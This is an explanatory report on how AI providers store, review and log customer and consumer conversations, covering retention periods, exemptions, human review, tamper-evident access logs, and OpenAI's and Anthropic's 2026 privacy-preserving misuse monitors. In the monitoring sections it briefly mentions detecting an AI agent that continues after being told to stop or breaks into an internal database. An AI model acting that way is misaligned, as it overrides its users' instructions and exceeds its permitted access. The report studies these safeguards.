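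InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected objections to the data-sharing requirement. A regulated company would have to add Anthropic to its list of firms that handle its data, amend contracts and reconsider its legal basis for each use. One commenter's organisation could not legally share patient data with Anthropic because it had a health-data agreement with AWS but none covering Anthropic. A German user called the requirement a deal breaker. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, warned European customers that US authorities could demand data held by a US company.

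Farris also objected to how the change was introduced. The storage setting went live the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams, and AWS put the instructions for blocking it in a subsection of its documentation. In his article for Securosis, he argued that Bedrock was no longer neutral between customers and model makers.

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's new data retention rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* says the worry was that an investigation of a flagged conversation could expose customer data or company secrets to a rival.

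Some of these complaints came from anonymous commenters, but Anthropic later confirmed the main one, saying that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found models with data retention difficult to use. One commenter quoted by InfoQ defended the rule by saying that Anthropic was storing text to detect misuse, not to train its next model. That addresses concerns about training, but a hospital that isn't allowed to share patient records with a new company has the same problem however the company uses them.

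Soon after the dispute began, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw both models on June 12. It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the 30-day rule still in force, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. But it called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

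Less than a month later, on September 1, Anthropic announced a system that can keep conversation text in storage the customer controls. It also made a temporary exception that let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR) until the system was ready, and later extended the exception to Fable 5.2. The exception covers customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. On Bedrock, it lasts until December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

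AWS also stopped sending text to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the June setting as a legacy option that no longer shares anything with Anthropic. AWS keeps text from Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its own staff carry out any human review. This removes the objection that a new company receives the data, but not the objection to storing it.

The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is misleading because the requirement is still the default. A small firm that does not qualify for the exception must accept storage or use an older model. The length of storage is also less certain than "30 days" suggests. Anthropic's explanation of the rule gives 30 days, its list of Covered Models gives at least 30 days, and AWS gives up to 30 days, which is the only wording that sets a maximum.

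### What ZDR does not cover

The clearest exception is the one OpenAI makes for images flagged as possible child abuse material, which the law requires it to report. AWS makes a similar exception on Bedrock. It may block the request, store and review the flagged material solely to determine what it is, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, or to another authority.

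A company could hardly promise to discard this evidence at once and also report it properly. But the exception is triggered by a classifier, which can be wrong. If a children's hospital with ZDR uploads a photograph of a rash and the classifier flags it, a stranger at the provider may see a patient's body, which is exactly what the hospital chose ZDR to prevent. OpenAI's documentation sets no time limit for keeping such an image. A reasonable rule would be to delete it promptly once a reviewer finds it harmless.

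Other exceptions are technical. Several OpenAI features need stored text to work and are not eligible for ZDR, including saved conversations, uploaded files and batches of requests that run later. Even with ZDR, eligible features can keep some data briefly. To avoid processing the same long prompt twice, OpenAI may keep an encrypted form of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that made them. OpenAI may also keep audio replies for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue.

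OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for specific models, with advance written notice. Under one arrangement, it then stores the customer's text in encrypted logs that staff may not review unless the law requires it. Under another, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged text and have people read it. A customer that has promised its own clients that no AI provider will store their words needs to plan for the possibility of losing ZDR.

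### How much text a provider holds

Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day and keeps each for 30 days. After a month, it holds 300 million messages at any time. If its classifiers flag 0.01 per cent of messages, or 1,000 a day, and the service keeps those for two years, it will hold 730,000 flagged messages by the end of that period. The 300 million already includes 30,000 of them, so the total is 300.7 million.

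Flagged messages make up about 0.25% of that total, so a thief who copied the whole store would mostly get messages from people no classifier had ever flagged. Cutting the ordinary retention period from 30 days to 7 would reduce the number of their messages in the store from 300 million to 70 million, while extending it to 90 days would raise the number to 900 million.

The flagged messages also matter because staff are much more likely to read them. If only 8 per cent of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example of a rare threat, about 670,000 of the 730,000 messages are false alarms. More precise flagging would reduce the number of messages kept without catching fewer real threats. The number kept could also be much larger than 730,000, because Anthropic's notices allow it to keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat, which may contain dozens of messages.

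AWS uses both approaches on Bedrock. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps everything by default. At the flag rate in the example, keeping only flagged traffic would mean storing 30,000 messages instead of 300 million. But it would also mean discarding requests that look harmless at first and suspicious only alongside later ones. Anthropic's rule is meant to catch attacks made up of such requests.

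### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has explained why it wants to store text, but its public explanations do not show why 30 days is the right length. These explanations refer readers to a technical white paper for the threats the rule addresses, and give no figures for how many attacks a 7-day limit would miss or how many more a 90-day limit would catch. In its September announcement, Anthropic says only that detection requires storage for "a meaningful period of time".

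How long conversations need to be kept depends on the type of attack. In a best-of-N attack, software can send hundreds of variations of a prompt in an afternoon, so a week would probably be long enough to detect most of these attacks. An espionage campaign may continue for months, in which case even 30 days of conversations would show only part of it. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack. That is a good argument against deleting conversations immediately, but it supports keeping them for 7 days as much as for 30.

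The 30-day period may simply be an industry habit. Anthropic already deleted ordinary API text within 30 days, and OpenAI keeps its safety logs for the same period. A familiar period is easier to administer, and 30 days gives investigators time to act on late reports. Those are reasonable grounds for the choice, but they aren't evidence that keeping conversations for the extra three weeks helps catch attackers.

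In its September concession, Anthropic let selected customers use the same models for months without storage, which it had called essential. It may have judged established companies less risky than unknown ones, and its real-time classifiers still check their traffic. It also had a strong commercial reason to give way. Either way, storage was less necessary for these customers than the August report implied.

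A provider could test how long it needs to keep conversations by taking attacks it has already confirmed, hiding all but the last 7 days of each, and counting how many its monitors still detect. It could then repeat the test with 14 and 30 days. If the monitors detected almost all the attacks from 7 days of text, keeping the other 23 days would be hard to justify. The same records could not fairly test 90 days, because the provider would already have deleted most of the older text, and its list would be missing attacks that became visible only after two months. To test 90 days, it would need customers who agreed to longer storage, or simulated attacks.

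There is too little published evidence to choose between keeping conversations for 7, 30 or 90 days. Since a longer period exposes more people in a known and measurable way, the provider should have to show what it gains from each extra week.

### What deletion leaves behind

When a user deletes a Claude chat, it disappears from their history immediately, and Anthropic ordinarily removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If a classifier has flagged an exchange in the chat, however, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. Nothing in its notice indicates that deleting the chat shortens either period.

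The score could therefore outlast the conversation by up to five years. A score indicating that Martin once seemed violent reveals less than his account of the quarrel with Paul, but it is harder to challenge. If he appealed against a ban in the sixth year, nobody could reread the conversation to check whether the classifier was right. Old scores may help a provider recognise someone who keeps returning with new accounts, but it would be fairer to delete a score along with the text unless a person has confirmed the violation.

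Similarly, once a human reviewer has seen a Gemini chat, deleting it from the account does not delete the reviewed copy, which Google may keep for up to three years. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects Martin less than it might, because the conversation itself mentions Paul, the workshop and the lost clients. OpenAI also exempts chats from its 30-day deletion if it has already separated them from the user's account.

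Sending feedback creates another copy of a conversation. When a Claude user clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic may keep the associated data for five years. For Gemini users who have turned off saved activity, feedback can include the previous 24 hours of chats, and Google keeps what its staff review for up to three years. A person who sends feedback about one sentence may forget that they asked a medical question earlier in the chat.

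Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a document that the user saved to the Library, ChatGPT's file store. In business workspaces, OpenAI's backups may hold a Library file for up to 30 days after it becomes inactive. When a custom version of ChatGPT sends data to another company, that company's policy applies, and the data may remain there much longer.

Training is the hardest use of a chat to reverse. If Martin had allowed Anthropic to train on his chats, the company could keep a copy without his identifying details for up to five years. Deleting the chat or turning the setting off would prevent its use in future training, but would not affect training already under way or finished models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using vast amounts of text, so the model contains no separate file of Martin's words to remove. Most conversations probably leave no recognisable trace,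 but models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on.

A court can also order a provider to suspend deletion altogether, as happened to OpenAI in the *New York Times* case.

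## Who may open a conversation, and how access is recorded

A provider that stores conversations has to decide which of its staff may read them, for what reasons, and how it will find out if someone looks without permission.

### From flag to reader

Providers publish only parts of their procedures. Those parts, together with two ordinary security measures, limits on what a reviewer can open and for how long, suggest how a careful provider would handle Martin's flagged chat.

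Under Anthropic's rules for the business text it stores from Covered Models, no employee can read a conversation by default. When the safety software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can access it through a controlled process. Anthropic gives the flag only as an example, so other events, such as a report from another person, may also allow access.

A reviewer then asks to open the flagged chat. At Microsoft, team managers approve such requests as the need arises, an arrangement known as just-in-time access, so reviewers have no standing permission to browse. This check is weaker if a manager approves hundreds of requests a week and is also responsible for clearing the backlog. Approval from outside the team would be safer, at least for anything beyond the flagged chat.

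The permission should cover only what the reviewer needs, starting with the flagged exchange and the turns around it. A reviewer checking Martin's threat against Paul has to see the threat, but not last month's chat about Martin's bad knee. If the reviewer needs more, they make a second request, and the reason is recorded.

The reviewer reads the text in a restricted tool. Microsoft requires a Secure Access Workstation, a computer locked down for sensitive work, and Google confines review of flagged Gemini API text to an internal platform. Tools like these can block downloads, but they can't stop someone from photographing the screen. Neither company's description of human review covers what a reviewer may copy into an email or a case file. Such a copy can remain after the provider deletes the original on schedule.

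The system records the access as it happens, and the reviewer's permission expires, perhaps after a few hours. A reviewer who wonders a month later what became of Martin should not be able to reopen the conversation.

Even with all these steps, "no employee can read" means only that employees don't normally have permission to read conversations. Engineers who run a storage system can often give themselves access to its contents, so the promise also depends on how the provider restricts and records what they do.

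### Different rules for different customers

The table compares rules on reading chats for safety. The rules come from Anthropic's terms for Covered Models, OpenAI's help page on consumer data, Google's privacy notice for Gemini, the documentation for the Gemini API, Google's abuse monitoring rules for cloud customers, and Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it sells. A dash means the source describes no exemption.

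| Service | Who may read | Stated controls | Who can avoid human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Covered Models | A small set of approved reviewers | Controlled route; every access logged | – |
| ChatGPT, consumer | Authorised staff and service providers | Need to know; privacy training; all access logged | – |
| Gemini, consumer | Google's reviewers and service providers | Google disconnects chats from the account before service providers get them | – |
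| Gemini API | Authorised Google employees | Internal review platform | – |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Authorised Google employees | Only prompts that software has flagged | Customers with a master agreement |
| Microsoft, OpenAI's models | Authorised Microsoft employees | Manager's approval; secure workstation; reviewers in Europe for European deployments | Customers approved for modified monitoring |

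Among these services, only the two consumer ones expressly let workers from outside companies read chats. OpenAI's staff and service providers may open a consumer chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. If a Gemini user turns off saved activity, reviewers can no longer read future chats to improve Google's services, but they may still read them for safety.

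Large businesses can often avoid human review, while consumers can't. There is a case for this, since a provider knows who its large customers are and can expect them to supervise their own staff. But people confide more in a personal account than in a company's invoice-processing software, so the less intimate text often gets the strongest protection from human readers. A dangerous employee of an exempt company also gets less scrutiny than Ines does.

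Google's rules for a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work show how easily promises about storage can be confused with promises about reading. Google may log prompts and replies for up to 30 days. For customers with a master agreement, Google still says the logs meet zero data retention (ZDR) standards, because they stay in the customer's environment and Google has no right to have people read them.

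It can also be unclear which company's staff may read a chat. Google says customers must enable sharing of their prompts and replies with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud. Anthropic says the retained text stays in Google's environment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software runs inside that environment, but a hospital, for example, would want a written statement of whether Anthropic's employees can also open the text.

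### Project Lily

The best-documented case of people reading chats at scale concerns model improvement rather than safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article based on leaked documents and real prompts, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. Their work included training it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The material they reviewed could include whole conversations, some with sensitive personal information.

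The contractors did not see usernames, but according to Constantin, they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. OpenAI first runs a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI warns on the program's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Even if the filter removed Paul's name, people in a small town could still identify both men from Martin's story.

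Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that contractors may do this, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. It limits this to users who have turned on the setting that allows it, and says it removes account identifiers first.

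Removing names is harder in a safety review because they can be part of the evidence. A threat against "my former partner" is less specific than a threat against Paul at a known workshop. But a reviewer can judge the threat without knowing Martin's own name or email address, and software can apply a warning or ban to the account behind a case number. The provider would need to reveal who he is only if it was considering a referral or had to link several accounts.

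Google has narrowed its promise about account details. In its March 2025 notice, Google said reviewed Gemini chats were kept separately and "not connected to your Google Account". The October 2026 version omits that phrase. Google still promises to disconnect chats from accounts before sending them to service providers, which leaves open whether its own safety reviewers see the account. The edit doesn't prove that Google changed its practice, but users can no longer rely on the broader promise.

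### How a tamper-evident log works

A reviewer who looked up her former husband's chats would want to delete the record of it from the access log, and her employer might want it deleted too if he sued. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such a deletion, though it cannot prevent one.

It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the text almost certainly gives a different one. The log computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

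h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_i is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, changing an old entry affects every later fingerprint.

In a toy version with three-digit numbers, 412 means that reviewer 4 opened conversation 12. Each fingerprint is the previous one times 7, plus the entry, with only the last three digits kept. The starting value is 0.

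| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 731 | 7 × 412 + 731 = 3,615 | 615 |
| 256 | 7 × 615 + 256 = 4,561 | 561 |

Suppose reviewer 7 wants to hide that he opened conversation 31, so he changes the second entry from 731 to 732. If he leaves the fingerprints alone, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 616 for that entry instead of 615. But if he can edit the whole log, he can also replace the fingerprints. The second becomes 616, and the third becomes 568, because 7 × 616 + 256 = 4,568. The log is consistent again, and nobody who has only the altered version can tell that it was changed.

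Someone outside the company who had saved the original final fingerprint, 561, would notice the difference. They would also notice if someone deleted the end of the log, since a log cut back to two entries would end in 615. A saved fingerprint protects only the entries made before it, so the company has to hand over new ones regularly.

The toy calculation is too simple for real use because Reviewer 7 could also change the third entry to 249, which would bring the final fingerprint back to 561. Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find such a match.

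Checking a simple chain means recalculating it from the start. The transparency logs that cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes allow much shorter proofs. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log has only added entries to an older one. Many logs arrange their fingerprints in a tree, so an inclusion proof for a million entries needs only about 20 fingerprints.

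A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and give an auditor the one without the embarrassing entries. The conference slides *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) describe a defence in which independent witnesses check that each new version of the log is consistent with the last. If the customer and the auditor both accept only versions approved by the same witnesses, the operator can't easily give them different histories.

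### Records that business customers can see

Anthropic calls the internal log for Covered Models "tamper-proof" and says that reviewers cannot suppress or modify it. That addresses the risk of a dishonest reviewer, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a separate record, for eligible business customers, of each time Anthropic staff view their text. Customers can check this record on their own computers through a signed, append-only log, which is still in beta. Customers who save successive versions of the log have the kind of outside copy that would have exposed reviewer 7.

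Suppose a law firm sends documents to Claude through the API. If an Anthropic employee opens one of the messages, the firm receives a log entry with the time, the message's identifier, the employee's team and a reason, such as a safety review, but not the message's text. The firm can tell which client the message concerned only if it saved the identifier with its own files. The entry can take up to two business days to appear, so the firm can't use it to stop an employee who is already reading the message.

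Anthropic has expanded this system since June 2026, when it listed only two reasons, safety review and incident response, and did not mention a log that customers could verify. By November it had added the log and two reasons for preserving text beyond the normal retention period, a policy investigation and a child safety report. In June, a person always viewed text before Anthropic preserved it, but an automated system can now start preservation itself. The customer gets a record either way, including when Anthropic moves text outside the protection of a customer-managed key.

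The feature covers the API and some uses of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not Claude's business chat apps or consumer plans. An employer can therefore learn that someone read its automated requests, but not that anyone read its employees' chats. Companies that offer Claude to their own users can't enable the feature. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud have to rely on those hosts' records, and Anthropic does not offer the feature on Microsoft Foundry.

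Records like these are older than today's chatbots. Vijayan (2018), in *New 'Transparency' Logs Tell Customers When Google Accesses Cloud Data*, reported that Google had made access logs generally available for six cloud services. The logs are now on by default for every Google Cloud organisation, according to Google's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. They also cover flagged prompts on Google's cloud, so a customer should be able to see when Google staff open those prompts to check for abuse.

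Google's entries give more detail about the reader than Anthropic's do, including the person's type of job, their employer and the country they were working from, but not their name. Google also labels access by AI support agents, whereas Anthropic's access records leave out automated processing. Google Cloud customers can use an additional feature, Access Approval, to refuse some requests in advance, except in emergencies. A Google entry marked as a data read shows only that the employee had permission to see customer data, so counting these entries could overstate how much people read.

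### What a log leaves out

An entry marked "safety review" proves only that someone selected that reason, not that the reason was good. Even a perfectly preserved log can contain improper readings that nobody has examined. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* makes a related distinction between checking that an operator runs a log correctly and checking its entries for malicious activity. People often do some of these checks and assume they have verified everything.

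An investigator could look for improper access by matching every access to a flag, a user report or another approved case. This would reveal reviewers who opened a chat without an approved case or kept returning to one person's chats. Anthropic's customers can do little of this because the records don't distinguish one employee from another. Giving each reviewer a permanent code number would let customers spot repeated visits by the same reviewer without learning who it was.

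An access log can't record what a reader remembers. If Martin's reviewer once lived nearby, she may recognise the workshop and mention it to a friend. Confidentiality agreements discourage this, and showing her less of the chat gives her less to repeat.

Someone can also read a conversation without creating a log entry. An engineer might copy a database while fixing a fault, or a reviewer might share her screen with a colleague who has no permission. Anthropic tells customers that an empty log means none of its staff has viewed their content. That is true only for covered content, after allowing for the delay, and only if every way to reach the text goes through the tools that create entries. An outside auditor would have to look for other ways to reach the text, since the log can't show them.

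### Why consumers are not told

Consumers usually learn about a review only if the provider acts on it. Martin would find out if the provider warned him or closed his account. Ines, whose burglary scene was fiction, would hear nothing because the reviewer dismissed the flag. In the earlier example, about 1,000 of the 1,090 flags were false alarms. If reviewers opened every flagged chat and judged each one correctly, about 1,000 innocent people would never know that someone had read their chats.

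Technical difficulty doesn't explain much of this silence. OpenAI says it logs all access to consumer content, and Anthropic already delivers access records to businesses. Either company could use a record of who opened which chat to notify the account holder.

Secrecy during an investigation is a better reason not to notify the user. If Martin really planned to attack Paul, an alert could lead him to hide evidence or switch to another service. Notifying a business carries less of this risk, because the organisation that receives the notice is often not the person under suspicion. The argument for secrecy is much weaker once a reviewer has cleared the user and closed the case.

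A notice could also hurt the person it was meant to protect. If a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband and shares a laptop with him, he could see an email about a safety review and ask what she had written. Putting the notice in the account's privacy settings, without the topic or any of the text, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

If a provider disconnects chats from users' accounts before people read them to improve a model, it may no longer know whom to notify. Before removing the link, it could note in each account that it has selected a chat for review. Providers probably also have a commercial reason not to tell users, since few companies would want to remind millions of customers that strangers may read what they write.

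European law requires companies to tell people about such transfers of personal data in advance. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that this duty applies even if the recipient can't identify anyone. But Ines can't learn from a general warning in a privacy notice that someone opened her manuscript on Tuesday.

A fairer default would be to notify users soon after a reviewer clears them, but to delay or withhold the notice if it could endanger someone or harm an active investigation. The notice could give the date, the reason for the review and how long the provider will keep the chat. Ines would then know that her chapter had been flagged and could ask for it to go back to the normal deletion schedule.

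## Safety checks on data the customer holds or encrypts

A business can learn from an access log that someone at the provider has read its text, but only afterwards. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system meant to prevent their staff from reading business customers' text but still let software check it for misuse spread over many requests. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, after businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule.

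### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's older checks for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) examine each exchange separately, and OpenAI then discards the text. PSP compares related exchanges, so someone has to keep the earlier ones. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

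In the version of zero data retention (ZDR) called "ZDR with PSP", the customer keeps the text in storage it controls, so "zero" describes only what OpenAI keeps. Under ordinary ZDR, a hospital could choose to leave no copy of a prompt anywhere, but with PSP it has to store prompts and replies, which thieves can target and a court can demand.

OpenAI's software analyses this text for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. When it finds one, OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short alert that gives the type and severity of the suspected problem without the conversation's text. The customer receives a more detailed alert and investigates using its own records. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account, without its staff seeing the text. A customer who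 wants to appeal can send OpenAI the relevant material.

OpenAI also planned a version for text on its own servers. In August, it said that the customer would control the encryption key and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed "Private Retention with PSP", previously called "Eyes Off". As mentioned earlier, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs under this arrangement after withdrawing ZDR for a particular model.

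The documentation does not say who holds the key to these logs. OpenAI has a separate service for customer-managed keys, but the documentation applies it to the data that features need to work and does not mention safety logs. If OpenAI could not decrypt the logs, it would need the customer's help with any human review the law required. A business relying on the August promise should therefore ask for the key arrangement in writing.

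OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September. The November documentation cites a setup guide and an appendix of that paper, so the paper evidently exists. The citation does not show when OpenAI released it or whether non-customers can read it.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

With EFS, a business can keep its prompts and replies in its own cloud account, set the rules for opening them and keep the access log. The servers belong to Amazon or Google, although Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) describes them as the customers' own. A US company therefore still physically holds the data, which matters to a European customer worried about US authorities.

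Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A company could truthfully say that it uses EFS after turning on only one of these, so its employees and clients cannot tell from the name alone whether the provider's staff can read their text.

Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of recent traffic across sessions and accounts. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons and theft of a customer's login details. It can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the window's length, so it is unclear whether customers must keep 30 days of text or less.

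When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case from its storage or through an API and can feed it into its existing monitoring software. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or replies. The security team is responsible for looking up the conversation and deciding what to do.

Anthropic says it leaves human review to the customer because rules in many industries restrict who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and the customer's own staff already have the training and clearance. A week before the announcement, Gogia had said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

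Anthropic's wording on human access also became firmer. In September it said that EFS required no human review by its employees, which left open whether they could look. By November it promised that neither its staff nor the cloud host's could review the text. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Scott DePasquale, who heads a security group for large US banks, said that eight of its members had worked out with Anthropic when a person may look. Anthropic did not set out those conditions in its announcement.

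It is also unclear what Anthropic learns from a Safety Case. In its announcement, Anthropic promises to send flags directly to the customer but does not say whether it also gets a copy. Under its ordinary ZDR agreements, Anthropic has kept the results of its safety classifiers, but not the text, to enforce its usage policy. A customer could reasonably expect something similar here and has reason to ask how long Anthropic would keep any such record.

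### How the two systems compare

| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the text | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Holder of the key | Customer | Customer in the August plan; unstated in the November documentation | Customer, if it chooses this |
| What the software reads | Related exchanges | Related exchanges | A rolling window across sessions and accounts |
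| Signal | Category and severity | Category and severity | A Safety Case without prompts or replies |
| Who receives it | OpenAI; the customer gets a fuller alert | OpenAI; the customer gets a fuller alert | Customer; any copy for Anthropic unstated |
| Who reviews the text | Customer | Customer; OpenAI's staff if the law requires it | Customer |
| Appeal | The customer can send text to OpenAI | The customer can send text to OpenAI | No route described |
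| Status in late November 2026 | Documented option for approved API customers | OpenAI can impose it for particular models | Public beta for eligible customers |

OpenAI has not published how many customers use PSP. Anthropic opened the EFS beta in late November, and the first customers have the system in place. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the host runs the safety checks and the text never leaves its environment. EFS is not yet available on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic had also promised EFS for Claude Enterprise, its chat product for large organisations, but Pogorelec's November list of supported services does not include it. Employees using a chat window are the people most likely to type something personal at work, yet EFS may cover their chats later than it covers their company's automated software.

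Customers also need Anthropic's approval to use the system, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns applicants that filling in the form does not guarantee a place. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud host for storage and each time the software reads the text.

In the meantime, the temporary offer of ZDR continues for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not for the Mythos models. Some companies that build products on Claude can pass the offer on to their own eligible business customers, on terms they agree with Anthropic. While a customer uses the offer, Anthropic has no stored text to search for an attack spread over several days.

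### One request, from encryption to signal

Neither company's announcement explains how its software can read text that its staff cannot. At USENIX Security 2026, Tetali named encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation as ways to give customers firmer guarantees than a written policy. OpenAI has not said that PSP uses all of these, and Anthropic's announcement of EFS does not mention protected hardware or attestation. The example below shows how such a system could work, but either company's system may differ.

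A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer controls, and nobody can read the stored text without it. The customer normally keeps it in a key service, a program that grants or refuses requests to use the key. Confidential computing processes data in an isolated area of a computer where the chip encrypts the memory, so even the people who run the machine cannot easily look inside. Remote attestation lets that hardware prove to someone elsewhere which software it is running.

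Suppose Noor, a hospital toxicologist, asks a model how nerve agents affect breathing. Two days later, she asks which common pesticides act on the body the same way.

1. Noor's computer encrypts her first question for the journey, and the provider's server decrypts it on arrival. **The text is readable here**, because the model cannot answer it otherwise.
2. Once the model has replied, the provider's software creates a random key and encrypts the exchange with it. The hospital's key service then encrypts the random key with the hospital's own key. Both encrypted items go into the hospital's storage, and the provider deletes its readable copies.
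3. After Noor's second question, the safety check needs both exchanges. The provider starts the checking software in a protected area of a computer. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, using a hash function like the one in a tamper-evident log, and signs a report with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The hospital's key service checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the hospital has approved. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. If everything matches, it releases the random keys in a form that only the protected area can open.
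5. The software decrypts both exchanges, and the classifier reads them. **The text is readable here too**, but only inside the protected area.
6. The software sends the provider a signal, such as "chemical weapons, medium severity", and erases the text. The hospital also receives the identifiers of the two exchanges, so that its own staff can find them.

Some mathematical methods can compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for a large language model. In practice, a classifier has to run on unencrypted text somewhere, and designers can only limit where it runs and what information it outputs.

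If only the safety check runs in protected hardware, an engineer with enough access could still copy Noor's question from the ordinary server where the chat model runs. A more careful provider would run the chat model in protected hardware as well. Tetali lists "trust boundaries" among the open difficulties, and this is probably the most basic one, since a customer needs to know which machines and people fall outside the protection.

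Customer-managed keys provide much less protection without attestation. The key service then typically approves requests from the provider's software automatically, because the AI service could not work otherwise. The customer gets a record of those requests and can cut off access. Until the customer does so, the provider's software can read the text, and an engineer who can change that software might be able to read it too. Cutting off access also disables the safety checks, and a provider that requires those checks would have good reason to suspend the account.

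### A category is hard to check

The provider sees Noor's work only as "chemical weapons, medium severity", and a poisoner could produce the same signal. If the provider suspends the hospital's account, the hospital has to choose between losing the service and handing over questions that may describe a patient. Simply accepting the hospital's assurance on appeal, however, would do little to catch a real poisoner.

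The provider also loses its usual way of measuring mistakes. It can work out its precision, the share of flags that are correct, if its reviewers read every flagged conversation. If it sees only the category of each flag, it would have to rely on customers to report what they found, and a customer facing suspension has an incentive to say the flag was a false alarm. Anthropic has promised not to train its classifiers on text stored under EFS, so the mistakes customers uncover may not lead directly to better checks.

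When the hospital appeals, it could leave out an incriminating exchange or edit one before sending it. To guard against editing, the software could attach a fingerprint of each flagged exchange to the signal, so that the provider could later confirm that the hospital had sent the same text. Each fingerprint would need to include a secret random number, or someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint. The fingerprints would not reveal whether the hospital had left out relevant exchanges that the software had not flagged.

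Some of this difficulty comes from the privacy that customers asked for. Banks and hospitals can investigate an alert competently, and they know things that the provider's reviewers don't, including who Noor is and why she would ask about pesticides. An honest customer with a good security team may therefore clear more false alarms than those reviewers could. A small firm with no such team would gain much less from doing its own reviews. Gogia said that OpenAI's system moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it.

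### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Both systems work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's login and uses the account to attack other companies, the bank wants to know, and its security team will probably act on an alert. The same is true when an employee misuses the account or an AI agent gets out of control.

If the customer is running the attack, sending it the alert warns the attacker. OpenAI at least receives a category and a severity, so it can suspend a suspicious account without the customer's cooperation. As Anthropic describes EFS, the customer leads the response after a flag. Against a dishonest customer, Anthropic's other defences probably matter more, including the classifiers that check each request as it arrives and the approval a company needs before joining.

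A dishonest customer might also delete the worst exchanges from its storage, or replace them with harmless ones, before the software can compare the text. The provider could detect this by keeping a fingerprint of each exchange, and could stop serving any customer whose stored text no longer matched. Keeping fingerprints would not break a promise not to store the text. Neither company said in its announcement whether its system makes this check, although it is central to catching dishonest customers.

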